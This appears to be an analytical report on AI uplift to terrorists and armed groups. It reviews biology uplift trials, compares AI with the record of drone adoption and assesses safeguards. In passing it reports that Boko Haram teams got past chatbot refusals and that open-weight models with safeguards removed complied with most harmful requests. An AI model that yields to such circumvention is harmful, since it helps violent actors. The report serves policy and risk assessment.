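An AI company can read what its users type, but it usually cannot see whether a victim paid, a reader changed their mind or a bomb worked. Its reports also describe only the accounts it found and chose to publicise. They probably overrepresent careless users and those whose activity exposes them, such as people who ask a chatbot to edit reports about their own covert work.

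Many users also divide their work between different companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. Boko Haram's teams used products from six companies, and a few people typed in questions for many others. Each company would have seen some odd queries from a few accounts, with little sign of the organisation behind them.

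Open-weight models are the largest gap, because their developers cannot see users' conversations or ban their accounts. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation, tested two such models with their safeguards removed. Ingram reports that the models complied with 89 and 100 percent of its requests. Nobody knows how many criminals or armed groups use open-weight models. The factions in Nigeria reportedly paid for commercial subscriptions, which suggests that in 2024 they cared more about convenience or quality than privacy. If companies get better at detecting such accounts, more groups may switch to open-weight models.

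*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes a proposal by Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, for a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine intelligence reports, account data and interviews. The centre could link one group's accounts across several companies and check the account data against what defectors remember. It would still have no record of what people ask models running on their own laptops, unless police or soldiers capture the laptops.

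## Experiments that measure how much AI helps novices

Former ISWAP members could describe what they asked a chatbot, but nobody can know how they would have managed without one. An uplift trial addresses this by giving some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing their results on a safe stand-in task. The main trials are in biology.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers assign people to the two groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, those most eager to use the chatbot might also be the fastest learners, and the results would then overstate how much the model helped. Random assignment spreads talent roughly evenly, but only when the groups are fairly large.

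The control group can use search engines, videos and textbooks but no AI. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now show AI summaries above their results, which the organisers have to block. Another option is to compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures how much a newer model adds, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

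*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) identifies choosing the stand-in task as the hardest part. The task has to be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and it should resemble something an attacker would need to do. It should also be hard enough that few people manage it without AI, because if most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to improve the results. But if almost everyone in both groups fails, the trial reveals very little. The paper recommends dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which shows where they get stuck.

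Finally, the trial needs a scoring rule, preferably one that the organisers publish before they see any results. A laboratory measurement is better than an observer's opinion, and the scorers should not know which participants had access to AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks, including measuring liquids precisely, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks represent skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

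The control group had 76 people. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before learning which group they were in. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them together so the scorers could not tell which group had produced each sample.

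The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

Other measures looked better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI users tended to get further, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be,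 because a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The low completion rate was the trial's biggest weakness. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rate the control group achieved, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

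The trial would probably have detected a very large effect, however. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies that can reliably detect a fivefold uplift, which here would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of four. Active Site, which ran the trial, draws a similar conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The models of mid-2025 clearly did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but they may have given a modest advantage that the trial was too small to confirm.

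### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five could use only the internet.

On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group completed the task. With only ten participants, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports a total of three for the control group, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

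The pilot is more useful for what the staff saw while preparing it. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could also use sound and video, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions kept mentioning a red button to press that their machines didn't have. The o1 model largely solved this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

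From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how AI helps and stop aiming for statistical significance. Close observation can explain a failure better than a success rate can. But without enough participants, researchers can't tell whether the behaviour they observe affects the results, so observation and statistical testing work best together.

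### Novices at a computer

AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight benchmarks (standard sets of problems). Some had written questions about viruses or molecular biology, while others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

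Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. Overall, AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure compares odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. That is still a large gain, although novices with AI got more than four out of five answers wrong.

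The exception was a long problem in virus design, on which the control group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. All the participants received the scientific paper that contained the key method. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the method. If they are right, part of the uplift on other benchmarks came from finding information quickly. They also accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions, so the result is uncertain.

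Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result does not mean that a novice with AI can replace a virologist.

The study also tested models working alone, so it is one of the few to include all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49 percent and the assisted novices 25 percent. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the assisted novices scored 28 percent and the best model 21 percent. Many participants checked the models' answers and were unsure what to do when two models disagreed, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

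The assignment was only partly random. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, switching between working with AI and without it. This controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, were randomly assigned to work on the programming problems either with AI or without it. The models had their ordinary safeguards, but nearly 90 percent of those who used AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

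### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

The obvious explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge. Someone who knows the right answer still needs steady hands to carry it out in a laboratory and has to notice when a sample looks wrong, and a written test measures neither skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn these skills from a mentor in the laboratory and that reading cannot replace this. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because the Massachusetts trial and the computer study used many of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

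Participants' opinions in the Massachusetts trial fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. The AI group also became less confident in the models between the second week and the eighth, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

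However, the pattern of successes does not fit so well. The organisers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder, and it begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a problem people solve on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked more closely at that task for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had made the right product, which suggested that the other 44 lacked practical skill. But many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to work out what each person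 had done in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the right product | 12 |

Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 31 had a plan that could not work, and another 17 had a good plan but failed to carry it out. The chat records show that the models often gave wrong advice. Among people with a workable plan, 41 percent succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count. That figure may make the practical work look easier than it was, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench.

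The laboratory result therefore reflects at least two problems. The novices lacked practical skill, and the models made mistakes that novices could not recognise. An expert might have noticed that a suggested piece of DNA did not fit, whereas a novice could waste days on it. Trusting the models more would have helped many people in the computer study, but it could have led to worse results in the laboratory.

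### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some biosecurity researchers think tacit knowledge was never as strong a barrier as people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

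Revill and Jefferson make an older version of the argument, that information technology in general has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Videos, for example, let people watch a technique that they once had to see in person. A chatbot could go further by coaching them.

The strongest reply to Jia and colleagues is that most of those graduates had teachers, working equipment and classmates to copy. Their success shows that many people can learn laboratory skills, but it is weak evidence that someone could learn them alone and in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on state weapons programmes also suggests that the scarcest knowledge belongs to experienced teams. Her conclusion could hold even if basic skills are easy to learn, because all three studies tested people working individually on short tasks.

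The Massachusetts trial gives each side some support. Most of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which supports Jia and colleagues. Yet so few could measure liquids accurately at first that, on the second day, the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the next task. After eight weeks, more than 90 percent of each group had failed to complete the three central tasks. Many beginners seem able to learn basic skills, but completing several difficult tasks is much harder.

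The evidence that models can act as coaches is weaker than the evidence that people can learn basic skills without a coach. AI users succeeded at growing cells more often and sooner, as we would expect if the models were coaching them. But people who used the models more did no better at this task, and neither did people who uploaded more photographs. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Better training in using a chatbot might have helped, as Hong and colleagues suggest, and a four-hour course is short compared with the repeated visits and continuing online support that ISWAP's commanders received.

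Much of the disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project needs. Beginners can learn basic technique with or without AI, so if that is enough, a model would help mainly by providing a correct plan. If the project needs expert judgement, a model would have to detect problems that the user cannot see or describe. Trials with harmless tasks can measure both kinds of help, but they cannot show which kind an attacker would need.

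### Have newer models closed the gap?

These results are old by the standards of AI. One of the researchers who ran the Massachusetts trial notes that developers released four frontier models during the trial (METR, 2026). Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 cope better with badly worded questions and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

If all 60 people who asked for materials in the DNA task had received a correct plan, and had the same 41 percent success rate at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, for the reason already given, and participants would still have had to complete the other tasks. But it suggests that fixing the models' mistakes could have roughly doubled success on this task without any improvement in people's practical skill.

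Models now score well above people on written tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published alongside the model in September 2026, gives a score of 58 percent on a virology test on which experts averaged 22 percent. In the computer study, novices using mid-2025 models scored 28 percent on a version of the same test, and novices without AI scored 5 percent.

Results were more mixed when people used Mythos 5.1 to plan a whole project. On a scale from 0 to 4, biologists gave it a median uplift score of 2, which means it saves an expert a meaningful amount of time. One chemist gave it 0. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design a dangerous agent on paper, and reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught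 more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The beginners in Massachusetts had a similar problem a year earlier. Anthropic still treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, because it cannot confidently rule this out.

In an exercise with a more hopeful result, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, designed ways to protect crops from an engineered disease. Only two teams included experts in plant disease, and judges could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. AI had largely made up for missing specialist knowledge, but all five biologists had doctorates, so they were far from novices.

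Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Judges estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model apparently saved a lot of time, but judges did not expect the plans to work, and none scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

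These exercises are weaker evidence than a trial with a control group. Participants are bad at estimating what they could have done without AI, especially just after using it, and nobody has tested the judges' estimate of 15 days. The exercises also produce only a document. Mowshowitz doubts that they would reveal in advance when a model starts to make a real difference.

AI still seems to speed up laboratory work less than other scientific work, even for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Developers are now testing some of the skills that a laboratory coach would need. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw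 experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. A high score would show that a model can interpret poor results, but not that a beginner could follow its advice successfully.

The newer evidence therefore makes a larger uplift in the laboratory likely, but it doesn't measure that uplift. The most direct test would be to repeat the Massachusetts trial with current models. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but METR's article argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money and that such trials should be run about every six months. Researchers now know from the original results roughly how often beginners succeed without AI, so they could choose a task that more beginners can finish.

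### What the trials leave out

Participants in all of these studies received things that armed groups and lone attackers had to obtain for themselves.

| Design | What participants received | Limits from the drone record that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts laboratory trial | An equipped laboratory, materials, pay, 156 hours of working time and prompt test results | Finding suppliers, setting up a workplace, combining the steps into one project, avoiding arrest |
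| Los Alamos pilot | The right materials and equipment, a safe workplace, two attempts and help from staff | The same limits, and the lack of a teacher |
| Computer study | Clear questions with known answers, access to several models and plenty of time | All physical work, supplies and workshops, avoiding arrest |
| Anthropic's planning exercises | Skilled participants, direct access to the model and a defined goal | Carrying out the plan, with all the supplies, practice and secrecy that this requires |

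Lone drone plotters lacked explosives, and the Islamic State lost its workshops. But a trial that gives supplies and a workplace to participants both with and without AI can't show whether AI would have helped anyone obtain them.

Working time is another difference. The 156 hours in Massachusetts were generous for an experiment, but Lyammouri and Milnes estimated that each pilot in the FLA's attack at Gao needed nearly 480 hours of training. The participants also learned quickly whether their work had succeeded. For the DNA task, they could send samples for analysis and get results within a day, while Aum Shinrikyo had no such service for its biological weapons.

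All of this makes the trials easier than a real project, but they don't necessarily overstate uplift. If AI is good at finding suppliers or planning a workshop, a trial that provides the materials and workspace will miss part of its benefit. Real groups can also choose their most talented members, let them work together and keep trying for years. ISWAP gave its AI teams to engineers and bomb-makers, while the volunteers in Massachusetts worked alone and included humanities students. According to METR's article, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

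Researchers could put some of the missing limits back. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest giving participants less time, incomplete materials or mislabelled samples, mainly to make the task harder for people without AI. These changes would also show whether a model can help someone work around a shortage or discover that a supplier sent the wrong thing. A trial could add a budget and make participants order harmless supplies themselves, but it could not reproduce the fear of arrest or the danger of asking a stranger for help.

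## Where the comparison between drones and AI holds and where it fails

The record of drone use includes the arrests, shortages and broken equipment that trials leave out, but drones are a different technology from AI. If AI helped armed groups and lone attackers about as much as consumer drones did, and about as quickly, most armed groups would carry out many small attacks after a delay of several years, with few deaths in each. Lone attackers would kill almost no one with the technology itself. Some differences between drones and AI make this estimate too high, and others make it too low.

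### Built-in skill and advice

A quadcopter does most of the flying for its owner, but a chatbot can explain how to jump a trench on a motorcycle and the rider still has to make the jump. Estimates of how much AI advice helps with physical tasks are therefore probably too high if they are based on the drone record.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) add in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that people who have fought in a war can pass on what openly available AI cannot, including how to use a weapon under real conditions, evade countermeasures and fit a new technology into existing tactics. They observe that armed groups have so far taken human skill from conflict zones, not knowledge about AI.

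But a chatbot can at least suggest why something went wrong, which a drone cannot do when it crashes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about this kind of help. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares it to technical support that guides someone through a complicated repair, except that it might last weeks or months. The laboratory trials found only weak evidence that mid-2025 models could coach beginners this way. If later models can, the estimate will be less excessive.

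### Supplies and breadth of use

Drones crash, and armed groups have to replace them. In November 2024 resistance groups in Myanmar attacked an airbase and a nearby army base with 24 drones. They had planned the operation for nearly a year and lost a dozen aircraft in the trials and the attack, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). Chatbot users don't lose equipment this way, so armed groups will probably adopt AI faster than they adopted drones. ISWAP's quick uptake also suggests this.

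The comparison holds much better for the attack itself. A would-be bomber needs explosives whether the plan came from a chatbot or a drone manual. If supplies are the bottleneck, the drone record is a fair guide to how little a better plan would change.

AI also has many more uses than consumer drones. Armed groups use the drones mainly to film, scout and drop or deliver small loads, while a chatbot can help with almost anything that involves language or code. CSIS expects terrorists to gain from AI in fraud, for example, because many groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons. In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, imagines militants in Africa capturing a Russian machine gun they can't operate and using AI to translate the manual into their own language. They could then use the gun to capture more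 weapons, and AI could help them with those too.

Small gains on many tasks can compound. Suppose an operation has five independent steps that must all succeed, and AI makes success at each step 10 percent more likely. The operation's chance of success then rises by about 61 percent, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. But if that chance started at one in a thousand, it is still below two in a thousand. The drone-based estimate is too low because AI helps with many tasks, but how much too low depends on whether AI helps with the hardest step.

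### Improvement, software and agents

Consumer drones improved every year, but a group had to buy new aircraft to benefit, whereas chatbot users often get a better model through the same account. Amodei describes how quickly the debate about biological weapons moved as a result. In 2023 sceptics said that chatbots offered nothing beyond Google, and later that chatbots could not help with a whole project. By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

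The largest public laboratory trial, held that summer, found no gain on its main measure, so Anthropic's figure may not apply to physical work. Even so, an estimate based on the pace of drone improvement is probably too low for AI. The estimate would be closer if the remaining obstacles were physical, because a better model doesn't supply a missing ingredient.

Harms done wholly in software have no counterpart in the drone record, because hackers and fraudsters need no munitions or workshops. The record is therefore close to useless for estimating how much AI helps with such crimes, and the estimate it gives is too low. Amodei still ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks, because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. According to Free Press Journal, he wrote in a later essay that frontier models now pose "very real risks" to cybersecurity and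 that biological risks might soon follow.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for the user, weaken the distinction between a product that acts and one that advises. Kempkey and colleagues judge that capable agents are likely to increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. They stress that they are predicting the direction of the change, not its size, and that the prediction depends on armed groups getting access to capable systems.

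Agents could also control aircraft. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects attackers to use drones that choose their own targets using small open-weight models. Armies hesitate to use such weapons because they might hit the wrong people, but many terrorist groups would accept that risk. He expects autonomous or partly autonomous attacks within the next few years. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups. He co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he acknowledges this commercial interest.

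A drone that finds its own target would further reduce the skill a pilot needs, much as automatic stabilisation did after 2013. But the Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* notes that Ukraine's most advanced drone tactics needed money, technical skill, infrastructure and custom software, and that it is unclear whether lone attackers or loosely organised groups could copy them on any scale. AI agents will probably make the drone-based estimate too low, but for physical attacks this is still a forecast.

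### The limit on a drone's damage

A small drone cannot carry much. ACLED lists a payload of about 100 grams for DJI's Mavic quadcopters and 2 kilograms for a larger model. A small bomb can occasionally set off something bigger, as one did at the ammunition depot in Deir ez-Zor, but even an excellent pilot cannot normally kill thousands of people with a quadcopter. The low death tolls in the drone record therefore partly reflect how little the aircraft can lift, and they are weak evidence of what the same people would do with a deadlier weapon.

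The risk can also be large even when the recorded harm is modest. Suppose AI contributed to 10,000 attacks that each killed one person, and to one more attack with a 1 percent chance of killing two million. The expected toll of that one attack would be 20,000, twice the toll of all the others combined. Yet 99 times out of 100, the record would show only 10,000 deaths. A forecast of similar attacks based on that record would miss most of the expected harm.

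The drone-based estimate is therefore far too low for the worst case. This does not make the worst case likely, and the drone record contains almost no evidence about its probability.

### What became of DJI's no-fly zones

Drone makers had some control over their products after selling them. DJI introduced a geofencing system in 2013 to keep its drones away from places such as airports and prisons. The aircraft compared its satellite position with a map of restricted zones and would not enter them, although users with verified accounts could unlock some (Fortune, 2015). When DJI added a zone around Washington, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared the system to the software locks on films and music and predicted that it would fail in the same ways (*Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, 2015).

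In late February 2017, during the battle for Mosul, DJI quietly added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, and an outside analyst discovered them (Engadget, *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists*, 2017). By June, a Russian company was offering modifications that removed DJI's limits (Reagan, *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature*, 2017). The customers Reagan described were hobbyists annoyed by the restrictions, not militants, but the product showed that people could get around them. Drone bombings near Raqqa were still frequent in June.

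Schneier was right that people would break the locks. The zones may still have stopped some pilots who did not know how to remove them, but there is no public estimate of how many attacks they prevented.

DJI has since given up on blocking flights. It began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024, and in the United States a year later. On 17 November 2025, DJI (2025) announced that all its remaining no-fly zones worldwide would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", which alert pilots but let them decide whether to fly.

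DJI says its geofencing system was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce rules. In its view, pilots are responsible for where they fly, and the old zones delayed legitimate users, including public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. It points out that regulators had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory and chose other measures, such as requiring drones to broadcast an identity. This explanation makes sense for a hobbyist near an airport but poorly describes the zones over Iraq and Syria, which were apparently meant to keep the Islamic State from flying.

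The Lowy Institute reports that the European Union requires drones to have geofencing capabilities, while the United States and Australia do not. A person who builds a drone from parts can leave out the geofencing software in any of these places.

### Jamming and export limits

Myanmar offers better evidence on two other countermeasures. According to ACLED figures in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), resistance groups there launched more than 130 drone strikes in January 2024 but fewer than 40 in February 2025, a fall of about 70 percent. The true decline was probably smaller, because January 2024 came soon after a major offensive and ACLED counts drone strikes during ground fighting as battles.

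The army had put jammers at almost all its major bases to cut the radio link between drones and their pilots. Many of these jammers blocked four radio channels up to a kilometre away, while most resistance drones could use only three. Groups with more money could adapt, but one small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground. At the town of Falam, resistance fighters could not use drones against the last army base because of its jammers, but they still captured it with small arms.

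China limited exports of drones and parts in late 2024, after the army asked it to. The price of an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250, although border closures, inflation and a weaker currency also contributed. Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report, told DW that the army could order a thousand drones at once while resistance groups were trying to get two in three months.

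The political scientist Zachary Abuza replied that the export limits had slowed the resistance's purchases but not stopped them, because buyers searched electronics markets for parts. Resistance strikes also began falling in early 2024, before the limits, so jamming or the course of the war must explain why the decline began.

Jamming works only until the other side finds a way round it, such as controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which leaves no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones' share of those used by Ukraine's National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70 percent. Hezbollah released its first video of a fibre-optic attack on an Israeli tank in March 2026. An expert close to the group estimated that its drones cost $300 to $400 each (Stracquadanio, 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*).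 The drones need experienced operators, because careless flying damages the cable, but simulators have shortened the training.

Armed groups can use countermeasures too. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group in Myanmar, was bringing down the military's drones with electronic warfare, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

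### Control over AI models

The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers, has more control than DJI ever had. Besides monitoring and banning users, it can change the safeguards for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. For some of its models, these classifiers account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. If armed groups could use only hosted models, they would have less freedom to use AI than they had with drones, though not much less, since Boko Haram's trained teams often got past refusals.

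An open-weight model is closer to a home-built drone, and in some ways harder to control. Export limits hurt Myanmar's resistance because it kept losing aircraft and needed more. A downloaded model never needs replacing, and jamming can't stop it from running on a laptop. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2026 and judged that the newest were probably not far behind the large companies' models. Many are variants of one another, so the number of distinct options is smaller, but an armed group needs only one that is good enough. The drone-based estimate is too low for open-weight models.

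Fishman wants companies that host open-weight models to look for patterns of abuse, as the leading developers do. He accepts that this would not stop terrorists from running a model on their own computers. Controls on materials still work in that case. The United States does not legally require companies that make DNA to order to check what they are selling. Amodei supports such a requirement and cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus.

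DJI's decision to end its no-fly zones also shows the risk of relying on voluntary safeguards. Amodei fears that AI companies will drop their classifiers to save money, because no law requires classifiers. DJI gave different reasons, but it was free to end the zones in most markets, and AI companies could also cite the delays their safeguards cause legitimate users.

### Conventional attacks or mass-casualty weapons?

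These differences underlie a dispute about which dangers deserve the most attention. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less capable attackers becoming modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which AI cannot remove. AI will also help the police, for instance by translating intercepted calls or spotting suspicious purchases.

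This prediction fits the drone record well for the typical group. It is less reassuring about rare events, and CSIS itself says that small probabilities of catastrophe justify "sustained vigilance". Groups that have been cautious can also change quickly. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was not using social media more, and three years later it was doing so in earnest.

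HSToday quotes Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, as saying that terrorists' adoption of AI "has been significantly underestimated in both scope and character". She told AFP that it had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA. But wide adoption doesn't prove a large effect. Two factions with foreign trainers may use chatbots every day and fight only slightly better, which would fit CSIS's prediction.

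Her claim still matters because chatbot use is hard to see from outside. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that groups aren't using AI than that they aren't using drones, and an analyst who treats the two alike will underestimate how many groups use AI.

Brobst thinks AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He compares two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14, and the Paris attacks killed 130. He thinks knowledge, planning and logistics explain most of the difference within each pair, and that AI can help with all three. He wants companies to hire experts on conventional weapons, work with the police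 to identify dangerous accounts and restrict help with translating weapons manuals.

The attackers in each pair differed in more than information, though. Brobst notes that the Oklahoma City bombers had military training, and the Paris attackers belonged to an organisation that could supply people, money and weapons. A chatbot might have improved the less deadly attackers' plans without giving them such training or support.

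The developers give motive as well as severity as a reason for putting mass-casualty weapons first. Amodei argues that the people able to make a biological weapon have usually been highly educated, with stable careers and a lot to lose, so very few of them want to kill at random. AI could give their ability to people who do want to. He worries most about biology because a disease spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatment take time to organise.

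Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, which is that many violent people may lack the patience for months of work, and that a disease appeals little to someone who wants to choose the victims or imagines a military-style attack. The drone record offers some support, since the deadliest lone attackers who owned drones chose guns for their attacks. He calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection", because the motive has to appear only once and some terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, spend a long time preparing. He would still bet that no attack will come immediately after one becomes widely possible.

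Comparing expected deaths does not settle whether deadlier bombings or a rare catastrophe is the greater danger. If AI turned one bombing like Boston's into one like Oklahoma City's, it would cause 163 more deaths by Brobst's figures. A one-in-6,000 chance of an attack that killed a million people has about the same expected toll. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so people who agree on all the evidence can still rank the two dangers differently. Fishman thinks companies should prepare for both, and he notes that AI developers have commercial and political reasons to emphasise the most dramatic national security threats.

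Weighing the harm each safeguard would prevent against its burden on ordinary users may be a better way to choose safeguards than ranking dangers. Blocking detailed help with biological weapons affects few ordinary users and might prevent an enormous loss. Refusing to translate weapons manuals would inconvenience soldiers, collectors and historians, while armed groups could use an open-weight model instead. Brobst's proposal to look for dangerous accounts seems more promising for conventional attacks, because the user's intentions often matter more than any single answer.

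In the table, "too low" means that AI is likely to give more uplift, or cause more harm, than the drone record suggests.

| Feature | Estimate based on drones | What could reduce or reverse the error |
|---|---|---|
| Skill built into the product | Too high for advice on physical tasks | Models that can coach a beginner |
| Physical supply | Too low for speed of adoption, about right for attacks that need explosives | Poor internet access or fear of surveillance |
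| Breadth of use | Too low | No help with the hardest step |
| Speed of improvement | Too low | Obstacles that are mainly physical |
| Harm done wholly in software | Too low, and drones are a poor guide | Defenders who use AI equally well |
| Agents that act for the user | Probably too low | Unreliable agents, or a lack of equipment |
| Severity of the worst attacks | Far too low | Few attackers with both the motive and the patience |
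| Visibility of adoption | Too low for the number of users | Company records, defectors and captured devices |
| Control over hosted models | Too high | Trained users who get past safeguards |
| Control over open-weight models | Too low | Weaker models, or controls on materials |

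## Estimating real-world uplift with risk models, forecasts and the drone record

Laboratory trials measure task uplift, but governments and AI companies need to know about outcome uplift. Risk models are the usual way to estimate the second from the first. They break an attack into parts, put a number on each part and multiply the numbers. The drone record can supply a few of these numbers, trials can supply others, and experts have to guess the rest.

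### A formula for expected harm

The simplest model has three terms:

Expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

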